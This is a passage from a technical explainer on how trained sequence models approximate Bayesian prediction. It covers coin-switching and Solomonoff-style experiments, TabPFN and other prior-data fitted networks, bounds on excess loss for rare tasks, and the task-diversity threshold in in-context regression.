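Genewein and colleagues trained five architectures on sequences from each prior: a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, versions of both with an added stack memory, and a transformer. They trained each from ten random starting points and measured its average regret over 10,000 new sequences, relative to a reference that knows the switching times and the biases. Even a Bayes-optimal predictor has some regret against that reference, so the test is whether the networks have more regret than the exact algorithm.

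On sequences from the LIN prior, the networks' regret almost exactly matched the optimum for every architecture and starting point. PTW sequences were harder. The best run of each architecture came close to the optimum, though the plain RNN's error was slightly larger, and some architectures trained less reliably than others. If other runs of the same architecture reached the optimum, a poor run suggests that training failed to converge rather than that the architecture can't represent the optimal predictor. Larger networks also had lower regret in preliminary tests. The transformers trained smoothly at every size, with little difference between starting points, and the deepest, with 16 layers, did best.

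The experiments also included two other kinds of sequence. When switches came at fixed intervals, the networks learned the schedule and performed as well as the KT Oracle. When segment lengths were uniformly random, no exact algorithm was known, but the networks had lower regret than LIN, which isn't optimal for that pattern.

These results extend the match to problems where the optimal solution is a non-trivial algorithm, but they cover only binary data and a few patterns of switches. Genewein and colleagues expect the results to carry over to more complex segments because the switching times seem to be the difficult part, although they call this speculative.

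### Testing the same networks on other data

A network could do well on these sequences with a general strategy of forgetting old flips. To test whether the networks had learned something more specific, the experimenters trained them on PTW or LIN sequences and then tested them on sequences with uniformly random segment lengths. The networks trained on LIN sequences performed about as well as the LIN algorithm. Those trained on PTW sequences did slightly better than the PTW algorithm, but the ones that had matched it most closely in training tended to lose this advantage, as one would expect if they had learned the PTW prior along with its weaknesses.

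They also trained networks on sequences of 256 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. All architectures got worse as the sequences grew, although none broke down completely. The LSTM held up best, with or without a stack, and the RNN with a stack did worst. In an example with 512 flips, the transformer's forecasts got noticeably worse from about step 256, where its training sequences had ended.

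Part of this loss comes from the prior the LSTM learned in training, not from the length itself. Under PTW, a switch is most likely in the middle of the sequence, which is step 128 of 256 flips or step 256 of 512. On a sequence of 512 flips with no switch, the LSTM did worst relative to PTW around steps 128 and 384, as if it were still applying that prior. Networks trained on 32 flips also did worse on shorter sequences than networks trained at those lengths, which memory limits can't explain.

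### Learning from random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, chose a much larger set of hypotheses: all computer programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed this form of prediction in 1964. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long has prior weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so short programs count for more. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

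$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

$U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Because the programs are deterministic, updating in principle only requires removing every program whose output disagrees with the data and rescaling the weights of the rest. If a computable source generates the data, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But no algorithm can compute $M$ exactly, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general method can identify them.

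One can still sample from $M$ by feeding random bits to the machine as a program and recording what it prints. A given program of $\ell$ bits then has probability $2^{-\ell}$. The training loop is the same as for coins, with programs as tasks. To keep each run finite, the experimenters stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 symbols of output. The target was therefore a truncated version of $M$, which approaches $M$ as these limits grow.

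They also proved that, under mild conditions, the program distribution can favour some programs over others and still be universal, as long as every program keeps a positive probability. This is useful because most random programs print nothing of interest. In the small programming language they built, a better-chosen distribution produced 137 times as many interesting programs. However, the theorem concerns unlimited data, and a network trained on a finite sample will mostly learn the patterns the chosen distribution makes common.

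Before testing the networks on programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on a simpler problem with a known solution. In a *variable-order Markov source*, the probability of the next bit depends on the most recent bits, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. For example, after a 1, the next bit might be 1 with probability 0.9, whatever came earlier, while after a 0, the probability might also depend on the bit before the 0. A tree can represent such a rule, and an algorithm called *context tree weighting* (CTW) computes the exact average over all trees up to a chosen depth, here 24.

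The experimenters trained three sizes of each architecture (plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, networks with an added stack or tape, and transformers) on 64 million sequences of 256 bits. Larger networks had lower regret in every architecture. The largest transformer matched CTW and the largest LSTM came close, while the plain recurrent networks and the networks with a tape did worst. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. A transformer can therefore match the optimum at every position covered in training without having learned a procedure that works at later positions.

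### When nobody can compute the exact answer

The random programs have no counterpart to CTW, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the optimal loss instead. If a program with prior probability $P(p)$ printed a sequence, the ideal predictor's loss on it is at most $-\log P(p)$, by the same argument as the regret bound in the second section. For a program with prior probability $2^{-30}$, the ideal predictor loses at most 30 bits over the whole sequence, or about 0.12 bits per symbol if the sequence has 256 symbols. Uniform guessing among the experiment's 17 symbols would lose about 4.1 bits per symbol. The researchers tightened the bound by deleting instructions that cancel each other out.

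All the networks had a lower average loss than this limit. This is an achievement because the limit is calculated using the program behind each sequence, which the networks were not given. But the limit is loose, since many programs can print the same sequence. If a thousand equally probable programs do, the ideal loss is about ten bits lower than the limit calculated from any one of them. A network can therefore have a loss below the limit and still be far from the optimum. Nobody knows how far these networks were from it.

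One can still compare the networks with one another, because the difference between two networks' expected log losses equals the difference between their KL divergences from the target (see the second section). By this measure, larger networks came closer to the target, as they did with the Markov sources.

Universality is even harder to check, because it covers all computable sources and an experiment can test only a few. Grau-Moya and colleagues took networks trained on random programs and tested them on the Markov sources and on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing on the algorithmic tasks, and the LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. These results show that random programs contain some patterns that are useful elsewhere, but beating random guessing is only weak evidence. The team writes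 that it can't guarantee that its networks share the universality of Solomonoff's method. It also notes that random programs rarely produce anything resembling the tasks people care about, whereas the text used to train language models naturally does.

### Simulated datasets as a practical tool

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), described in the second section, put the argument into practice. The designer writes a program that simulates datasets, trains a transformer on its output and then applies the transformer to real data. Müller and colleagues first tested this in 2021 on *Gaussian processes*, a family of priors over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. If the smoothness and scale of the functions are fixed, the posterior predictive has an exact formula. The PFN's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. Its loss stayed very close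 to the optimum for datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and training on more simulated datasets brought it closer.

When the smoothness and scale are unknown too, the formula no longer exists. Müller and colleagues compared approximations by their log loss, which again ranks them by KL divergence. The PFN had a lower loss than two standard methods. It was more than 200 times as fast as the one that settles on a single best-fitting smoothness and scale, and at least 1,000 times as fast as a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler. (These speeds leave out the one-off cost of training.)

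They then applied the method to predicting one column of a real table from the others. They simulated training data by drawing a random neural network and passing random inputs through it. On 20 small datasets, with 30 labelled rows at a time, the PFN had an average rank of 2.8 among eight methods. The next best was XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, with 3.4. The PFN's probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of 0.025 against 0.066. The PFN took 13 seconds on all the datasets, while tuning and running XGBoost took about 20 hours.

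Nobody knows the distribution that real tables come from, so there is no Bayes-optimal score to compare with. The accuracy of a prior-data fitted network (PFN) on real data depends both on how well it approximates the posterior predictive distribution and on how closely the simulated datasets resemble the real ones. Accurate inference doesn't correct for a bad prior. A suitable prior can make up for rough inference, however, so a good result on real data doesn't show that the network closely approximates Bayesian inference.

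### TabPFN

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which the company Prior Labs now develops. Its simulator builds random *structural causal models*, sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes and some noise. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that pretraining used about 130 million simulated datasets. The model sizes in the table below come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), and most of the descriptions of the training data come from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). If a version has separate models for predicting classes and numbers, the table gives the size of the class model.

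| Version | Simulated training data | Maximum rows | Maximum features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | Causal models and random neural networks | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | Causal models | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | More varied causal models | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 (2026) | More varied causal models | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
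| TabPFN-3.5 (2026) | As TabPFN-3, with more wide and grouped tables | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

These limits can change from version to version. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), for example, gave that version's limit as 50,000 rows. On datasets with up to 10,000 examples, the second version of TabPFN already did better in five seconds than any rival method did after four hours of tuning, according to *Position* (2025).

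In September 2026, Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN-3.5, reported that the model ranked first on seven benchmarks. One of them, TabArena, compares 89 methods on 51 datasets. By the company's own figures, the strongest TabPFN-3.5 variant won 96% of its TabArena comparisons with the best conventional model, but only 57% of those with the best rival network of the same general kind. On four of the seven benchmarks, including TabArena, the top result came from a "Thinking" variant that does extra, undisclosed computation for each prediction, so those results don't come from a single pass through the network alone. The ordinary version ranked first on ScoringBench, which scores whole predicted distributions and so tests the theory more closely.

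These networks are weaker on large tables and on data whose test rows differ systematically from the training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Openly available networks of this kind did well on tables with up to 100,000 rows, but decision trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on grouped data, where a model might have to make predictions for a hospital that is missing from its training rows. The benchmark and TabPFN-3 share some authors. Prior Labs itself reports that tuned conventional networks still outperform TabPFN-3.5 on grouped, time-ordered and large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matches them on grouped and time-ordered data when large tables are excluded.

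The Bayesian account suggests simulating grouped data to improve results on it. Prior Labs changed its simulator to produce tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows, and results on grouped data improved. The new version also has a network twice as wide and encodes the table's cells differently, so we can't attribute the improvement to the new prior alone.

### Benchmark scores and Bayesian accuracy

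None of these rankings measures how closely TabPFN approximates the posterior predictive of its own simulator, which nobody can calculate. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) notes that concrete evidence of PFNs approximating the right posterior predictive still comes mainly from Müller and colleagues' work on Gaussian processes and small neural networks. The Bayesian interpretation of later TabPFN versions is based on the training objective rather than on a comparison with exact answers.

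One small sign that the approximation is imperfect is that TabPFN-3.5, by default, combines eight predictions made on differently ordered copies of the table. If order carries no information under the prior, exact Bayesian inference would give the same prediction for every copy, and combining them would change nothing.

Benchmark scores may also be too coarse to reveal errors in the inference. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared the full TabPFN-3 with a version using half of its 24 layers on eight medical datasets. The shorter version never scored more than 0.003 below the full one. Half the layers may be enough for accurate inference, or these datasets may not require accurate inference. The same tests also help check the developer's claims. The full TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on the three datasets for diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but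 lower on two collections of intensive-care records (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792).

A posterior predictive describes the next outcome, but not how precisely the data determine a quantity such as an average or a trend. A forecast of 50% heads could come from someone who has never flipped the coin or from someone who has counted 500 heads in 1,000 flips. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) shows how to recover this missing information from the network's forecasts. The general method is to draw a possible next observation from the forecast, add it to the data, update the forecast, and repeat until the quantity of interest settles. Many such runs give a range of final values, which would be wide for the unflipped coin and narrow around 50% after the 1,000 flips.

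Such a range still depends on the simulator. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that when PFNs estimate a treatment's effect, a prior that differs from the true process can systematically distort their answers. A designer can avoid inventing a prior by training models called *neural processes* on real datasets from many related tasks. But Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, point out that these models do poorly when only a few tasks are available. The same weights hold both the learned prior and the inference procedure, so a designer can't constrain the prior to reduce overfitting without also weakening the inference. Their model keeps the two in separate parameters, so the designer can fix part of the prior in advance and learn the rest.

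## How much is lost when training stops short of the optimum?

Stopping training short of the optimum adds little to the average loss, but a network with a small excess loss can still do very badly on a rare task. The excess loss is averaged over the task distribution, so a task that accounts for one training sequence in 10,000 hardly affects it.

### Where the excess loss comes from

The second section listed the conditions under which training reaches the Bayesian mixture. When they hold only approximately, a network can miss the mixture for three reasons:

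- **Limited capacity.** The *representation error* is the smallest KL divergence from the mixture that any setting of the weights reaches.
- **Incomplete optimisation.** Training stops at weights whose loss on the training sequences is higher than the lowest the network could reach. The difference is the *optimisation error*.
- **Finitely many sequences.** The weights that fit the sampled sequences best differ from those that fit the whole distribution best.

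The memoryless predictor of two coins is a pure case of limited capacity. However long it trains, its excess loss over three flips stays at 0.24 bits. (One bit is the loss from a forecast of 1/2. This section measures log loss in bits, which are smaller than the natural-log units used earlier by a factor of 0.69.)

All three causes contribute to the excess loss $\eta=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\xi$ is the mixture and $\pi$ is the network. $\eta$ is the total over the whole sequence, so a network that loses 0.001 bits more per flip than the mixture over 256 flips has $\eta=0.256$ bits.

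### The average cost

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what a given $\eta$ implies for individual tasks. Let $R_\theta(\pi)$ be the network's expected regret in task $\theta$. The network's regret exceeds the mixture's by

$$R_\theta(\pi)-R_\theta(\xi)=\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}.$$

Averaging over tasks turns $P(x\mid\theta)$ into $\xi(x)$ and the right side into the KL divergence, so the network's average regret is exactly $\eta$ higher than the mixture's. Li and Teng prove a similar result for squared error. The sum of squared differences between the network's forecasts and the true probabilities is, on average, at most $0.69\,\eta$ higher than the mixture's.

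The result depends on the measure of error. Suppose three quarters of the sources always produce heads and the rest always produce tails. The mixture's first forecast for heads is 0.75, but a forecast of 0.9 minimises the average squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. The mixture is therefore not the best predictor by that measure, and a small $\eta$ no longer guarantees a proportionally small increase in average error.

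### The cost in a single task

An average of $\eta$ can hide a much larger number. If one task has prior weight $w$ and all the extra loss falls on it, its share is $\eta/w$. Li and Teng prove that the network's regret in that task is at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right),$$

where $e/(e-1)$ is about 1.58. The first term in the bracket is the limit on the mixture's own regret from the second section. The second term is the price of the approximation. For an excess loss of 0.01 bits, the numbers are:

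| Prior weight $w$ | Limit for the mixture, $\log_2(1/w)$ | $\eta/w$ | Limit for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 | 12.1 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 100 | 179 |

For common tasks, the approximation term $\eta/w$ hardly matters. It equals the mixture's limit at a weight of about 0.001 and exceeds it at lower weights, because making a task ten times rarer multiplies $\eta/w$ by ten but adds only 3.3 bits to the mixture's limit.

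A short argument gives a similar bound. The extra regrets, weighted by the prior, add up to $\eta$. The rare task could therefore take more than $\eta/w$ only if the network did better than the mixture on the other tasks. It can do slightly better there by ignoring the rare task, because the mixture always reserves some probability for it. But the mixture gives every sequence at least $1-w$ times the probability that the other tasks' own mixture gives it. The possible saving is therefore at most $(1-w)\log_2\frac{1}{1-w}$, which never exceeds $1.44\,w$. Dividing by $w$ gives

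$$R_\theta(\pi)\le\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}+1.44.$$

In the last row of the table, this allows about 115 bits instead of 179, though the published bound is tighter for common tasks. The agreement is useful because Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised. The paper has no experiments.

### A network that never learns the rare task

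Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 training sequences are flips of a fair coin. The remaining one is always the same irregular string of 113 heads and tails. After about 13 matching flips, a Bayesian who knows this considers the fixed string as likely as the coin, and from then on she predicts it with growing confidence. Her total loss on the string is about 13.3 bits.

A network that forecasts 50% at every step loses 113 bits on this string, almost 100 more than the Bayes-optimal forecaster. Yet its expected excess loss is just under 0.01 bits, because the string is so rare and the constant forecast is perfect for the fair coin. This is exactly the worst case that the short bound allows. The network has learned the common task but not the rare one, which is unsurprising because learning the rare one would barely reduce the training loss.

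Li and Teng use a more general construction to show that the term $\eta/w$ is unavoidable. They start from the exact mixture and choose a task that always produces the same sequence. They then pick an opening of that sequence that the mixture produces with only a small probability $q$, and replace the next $N$ forecasts along the sequence with 50%. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss and takes effect with probability at most $q$, so together they raise the average loss by at most $qN$ bits. In the chosen task, however, the opening always occurs, so the network makes all $N$ bad forecasts. If almost no other task produces the opening, $q$ is close to $w$, and about $\eta/w$ forecasts can be replaced without raising the average loss by more than $\eta$.

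They prove that infinitely many such tasks exist under Solomonoff's prior over programs (see the previous section). For a task with a 30-bit program, the limit rises from about 30 bits for the ideal predictor to over ten million bits when $\eta=0.01$. A limit that large gives no guarantee for sequences of 256 symbols, like those in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments.

The construction shows that bad predictors with low excess loss exist, possibly a different one for each task. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. Li and Teng do point to earlier work on distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. In that work, better average results sometimes came with worse results on underrepresented groups.

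### Groups of tasks and shifted task distributions

Rare tasks can be common as a group. Suppose that testing draws tasks from a new distribution in which no task is more than $C$ times as likely as in training. Li and Teng show that the network's average regret is then at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2 C+C\eta\right)$$

above that of the Bayes-optimal predictor for the new distribution. If testing concentrates on one task of weight $w$, then $C=1/w$, which gives back the bound for a single task. For a group, $C$ is 1 divided by the group's total weight. A thousand tasks of weight 0.0001 together have weight 0.1, so with $\eta=0.01$ the limit on their average extra regret is 5.4 bits. One of them may still be much worse than that.

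Changing the programming language that defines the prior over programs is also a shift of this kind. If translating between the two languages changes program lengths by up to ten bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^{10}$, about a million.

The designer can respond by training more often on tasks that matter. If a fraction $\lambda$ of training sequences comes from an important group, the limit for that group depends on $\lambda$, not on the group's original frequency. The same calculation applies to fine-tuning a trained network on new tasks while replaying some of the old data. With 90% new data and $\eta=0.01$ on the combined data, the limits on average extra regret are 0.3 bits for the new tasks and 5.4 bits for the old ones. These figures assume that $\eta$ stays that low, which may not hold if the new combination is harder to learn.

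Li and Teng also consider changing the training goal. With labelled groups, training can minimise the excess loss of the worst group, and the network doesn't need the labels afterwards. Without labels, training can minimise the average of a higher power of each sequence's loss, which penalises very large losses more. Squaring the loss, for example, replaces $\eta/w$ in the bound with $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, although $\eta$ then measures the shortfall on the squared loss. The new optimum gives unlikely sequences more probability than the Bayesian mixture does, which lowers average accuracy somewhat but protects against very large losses.

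For networks that learn functions from examples, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, reach a similar result with squared error. If all function values lie between $-B$ and $B$, the network's error on the new distribution is at most

$$4B\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,\varepsilon}\;+\;2\times(\text{the Bayes predictor's own error}),$$

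where $\varepsilon$ is the network's excess squared error in training. The factor $\chi^2+1$ is the ratio of a task's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. It is 1 if nothing changes and $1/w$ if testing uses a single task of weight $w$. With $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $w=0.0001$, the first term is 40, although the squared error can't exceed 4. As with log loss, the average gives no useful guarantee for so rare a task.

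The formula is more encouraging for moderate shifts. Only the first term depends on the shift, and a larger network with more training data can make that term arbitrarily small. Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer, trained on functions of varying smoothness, then learns each new function at the best possible rate for that function's smoothness. The theorem doesn't specify the network size or the amount of data needed, but both grow with the shift. In their simulations, a 24-layer transformer had lower error on smoother functions, and its error changed little under a shift.

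### When the training data are finite

So far $\eta$ has been the excess loss on the true distribution, but a training program can compute only the loss on its samples. Li and Teng prove that, for a network trained on $m$ independent sequences of fixed length, the chance that its excess loss noticeably exceeds the sum of representation and optimisation error shrinks exponentially with $m$.

The expected excess loss can nevertheless be infinite for every $m$. Suppose a designer allows only two forecasts for a fair coin, a 25% or a 0% chance of heads. If all $m$ training flips come up tails, the program picks the 0% forecast, and the loss becomes infinite at the next head. All $m$ flips come up tails with probability $2^{-m}$, and any positive probability of an infinite loss makes the expectation infinite. Squared error avoids the problem because the error of a single forecast is bounded. By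 that measure, the expected average excess loss is at most the two errors plus a term that shrinks exponentially with $m$.

The exponential bound can still require a very large number of training sequences. The proof relies on every possible sequence appearing about as often as expected, so the number needed depends on the rarest ones. For ten flips of coins with uniformly random biases, each of the rarest sequences has a probability of 1 in 2,772. With that value, the proof's formulas require more than four billion training sequences to be 99% sure that sampling adds less than about two bits to the excess loss. Ortega and colleagues trained their coin predictor on 100,000. Networks can learn from far fewer sequences than the proof requires because they use similarities between histories, which the proof does not take into account.

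### How quickly the network approaches the Bayes predictor

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* derives a more informative rate for one kind of network. Each training sequence contains $p$ examples of a hidden function $f$, and there are $N$ sequences, each with a new function. The functions belong to several families, such as linear functions. After seeing some examples and a new input, the network outputs an estimate $M$ of the function's value there. Its expected squared error splits, much as in the second section, into

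$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(M-f)^2\bigr]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\bigr]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid\text{data})\bigr]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

In the fourth section's example of a normal distribution with a hidden mean, the posterior variance of the mean is 0.1 after nine values. If the network's estimate typically differs from the Bayesian one by 0.1, the Bayes gap adds another 0.01. More training would shrink only the Bayes gap, while more data in the current sequence would shrink the posterior variance.

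The theorem about the Bayes gap covers a simplified transformer that turns each example into $m$ features, averages these over all examples, and passes the average and the new input to a second network. Averaging loses nothing essential because the order of the examples doesn't matter. The proof requires bounded inputs and function values, independent examples within each task, and a Bayes predictor that changes smoothly with its data. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training set, so the bound doesn't include optimisation error.

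Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected Bayes gap is then at most

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N.$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs plus one, and $\alpha$, at most 1, measures the smoothness of the Bayes predictor. The first term is the representation error, which more features reduce. The other terms come from finite data, and one of them grows with the number of features. With the best choice of $m$, the first two terms together shrink like $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. For five inputs and $\alpha=1$ the exponent is $-1/4$, so halving this part of the bound takes 16 times as many examples. Longer sequences help with it as much as additional ones do, but they don't reduce the last term, $1/N$, which only more tasks can lower. (The next section looks at networks that saw too few tasks.)

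The second theorem concerns the posterior variance. It compares a Bayesian who has to infer the family with the best worst-case error that anyone could reach who knew the family. If the true family has prior weight $w$, the cost of not knowing it is proportional to

$$\frac{1-w}{w}e^{-Dk/2}+(F-1)e^{-ck}$$

after $k$ examples, where $F$ is the number of families. $D$ is the average evidence per example against the closest wrong family, and $c$ is another positive constant. Rarity affects only the first term, and the exponential soon makes up for it. With $D=1$, a family of weight 0.0001 needs about 18 more examples than one of weight 0.5 to bring that term equally low.

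Bayesian inference itself therefore loses little on rare families, as it did with log loss. But the Bayes gap is again an average over families, so even when that average is bounded, a family of weight $w$ can have a gap up to $1/w$ times as large.

### Measuring the Bayes gap

The experiments used a standard 12-layer transformer instead of the simplified one. It was trained on two equally common families of five-input functions, for which the Bayes predictor has an exact formula. The Bayes gap generally shrank as the number or length of the training sequences grew. A formula modelled on the theorem and using both quantities explained 91% of the variation in the gaps, while formulas using only one explained 3% or less. The paper treats this as support for the general pattern but not for the exact exponents.

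After training on 12.8 million sequences of 15 examples, the network had a Bayes gap below 0.01. Within three or four examples it did almost as well as a Bayesian who knew the family. A harder test used three families and more noise. The table shows mean squared errors from that test:

| Noise | Examples seen | Network | Bayes predictor | Bayes predictor told the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
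| 0.1 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23.94 | 22.43 | 6.12 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

The network's error falls as the Bayes predictor's does, but it is still 43% higher after five examples with little noise. In that row, the Bayes predictor gives the wrong families only 0.1% probability on average, yet its error is eight times that of the predictor told the family. A few bad cases can raise the average error this much because the families' functions are so different that mistaking one for another produces a very large error.

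In the two-family tests, each family supplied half of the training data, and the paper includes no test of a family that the network rarely saw. The experiments therefore support the theory for common tasks but do not test the worst case from log loss.

### Judging a rare task by the average loss

If we know only that a network's excess loss is 0.01 bits, we can conclude that its regret on a task of weight 0.0001 is at most about 115 bits. Reducing the approximation term to one bit would require an excess loss of 0.0001 bits over the whole sequence. For problems like the random programs, we won't even know the excess loss.

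The short argument above also applies to groups of tasks, so it limits how common failures can be. With an excess loss of 0.01 bits, the tasks on which the network loses at least ten bits more than the mixture have a total weight of at most 0.12%. A randomly drawn task is therefore very unlikely to be one of these failures, but the bound doesn't show whether a particular rare task is.

Ordinary tests can also miss large losses on rare tasks. Mikulik and colleagues compared outputs over 500 episodes, which is plenty for estimating an average, but a task of weight 0.0001 has a 95% chance of never appearing in that many episodes. Testing the task directly takes far fewer episodes. In the fixed-string example, a single run on the string would show the network losing 113 bits where the mixture loses 13.

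With a continuous prior, the bounds apply only to groups of tasks. Coins with a bias above 0.99, for example, have a weight of 0.01 under the uniform prior. A network probably predicts these coins better than the bounds guarantee, because if it has learned to count heads and tails on ordinary coins, it can use the same counts on extreme ones. The bounds don't reflect this because they hold for any predictor with the given excess loss, however it works. The irregular string has no similar tasks to learn from, so a network can learn it only from the string itself, which it sees once in 10,000 sequences.

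## Why do networks trained on finitely many tasks sometimes depart from the Bayesian answer?

A network trained on a fixed set of tasks can behave as if its tasks came from a much wider distribution. It then solves tasks that were not in its training set, but its training loss stays higher than it needs to be. This is probably because the solution for the wider distribution is simpler, so the network learns it first. Researchers still disagree about why the network keeps that solution.

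Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on a problem whose optimal predictor has an exact formula, and varied only the number of tasks.

### Two Bayesian answers to the same examples

Each task is a vector $w$ of eight weights that maps an input $x$, also eight numbers, to a target $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. The network receives up to 16 such pairs, predicts each target from the pairs before it, and is trained on squared error. Before training, the experimenters drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with fresh inputs and fresh noise, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the sequences.

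Two predictors are Bayes-optimal here, each for its own prior. If the prior contains only the $M$ training tasks, the best estimate of the weights is their posterior average,

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\bigl(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\bigr)^2\Bigr).$$

This is the *memorising predictor*. It still learns from context, but only by working out which stored task fits the examples. If the prior is instead the normal distribution that the tasks came from, the best estimate is *ridge regression*,

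$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far. Ridge regression stores no tasks, and for this problem it is the *generalising predictor*.

A version with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks have slopes of −1 and +1, and a new task has slope 0.3. After one example with $x=1$ and $y=0.3$, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 0.83 and ridge regression estimates 0.24. After four such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.28, so more data has moved the memorising predictor closer to +1, the wrong slope. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training task with slope +1, where after one example with $x=1$ and $y=1$ it estimates 1.00 and ridge regression estimates 0.80.

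### From memorising to ridge regression

The standard network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. Raventós and colleagues compared its predictions with both formulas, then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences without adding tasks.

| Number of training tasks | Network's predictions | Effect of more sequences per task |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $2^6$ (64) | Close to the memorising predictor | Closer to memorising |
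| Between $2^6$ and $2^{14}$ (16,384) | In between | Closer to memorising |
| $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more | Close to ridge regression | Closer to ridge regression |

In the last row, with 32,768 tasks, further sequences made the network better at new tasks, with a worse training loss as a result. This is surprising, since the network saw each task in about 3,900 sequences and one would expect more of them to teach it the individual tasks. The *task-diversity threshold* is the number of tasks at which the effect of more data reverses, here between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$.

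At the threshold, the memorising predictor is still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so even that many training tasks don't cover the space well enough to make the two predictors agree. The researchers also tested the network on weights halfway between those of two training tasks, after adjusting their length. With 32 training tasks the network did as badly on these as the memorising predictor, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

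This doesn't contradict the theorem from the second section, because the network hasn't reached the optimum, which here is the memorising predictor. Either the network can't represent that predictor (realizability fails) or training doesn't find it (convergence fails). When Raventós and colleagues call the result "non-Bayesian", they mean that it differs from the Bayesian answer under a prior over the training tasks.

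But the theorem is also of limited use for predicting how a trained network handles new tasks. Because the noise is Gaussian, a sequence from a new task is possible under the training distribution. The theorem therefore prescribes a forecast for it, but such sequences are so rare in training that the forecast hardly affects the loss. A predictor whose prior put 99% of its weight on the training tasks and 1% on the normal distribution would have almost the lowest possible training loss and still solve new tasks, given enough examples. The networks above the threshold don't behave like this predictor, since they lose accuracy on the training tasks as well.

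### What moves the threshold

The threshold is a property of the network and its training, not just of the tasks. *Weight decay*, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, lowers it consistently. (It also leaves the network further from ridge regression on new tasks, so it isn't free.)

Increasing a network's size can raise the threshold instead, up to a point. A network with four layers and half as many numbers per position as the standard one had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$. Making this small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, but widening the standard network made no difference. So capacity limits memorising in small networks, but width alone doesn't explain the larger network's threshold.

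To check whether the networks just needed more training, Raventós and colleagues trained the small ones for two million steps, four times as long as before. The threshold did not move. Below it, most networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The turning point came later with more tasks, growing roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks should delay it by a factor of about 1.9. Above $2^{10}$ tasks, the networks kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. This is evidence against under-training as the explanation, although no finite run can rule out a later turn.

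The threshold also grows with the number of dimensions, from about $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 dimensions to about $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32. This is slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which is exponential. With $2^{20}$ tasks, the memorising predictor gets further from ridge regression as dimensions are added, while the networks stay close to it.

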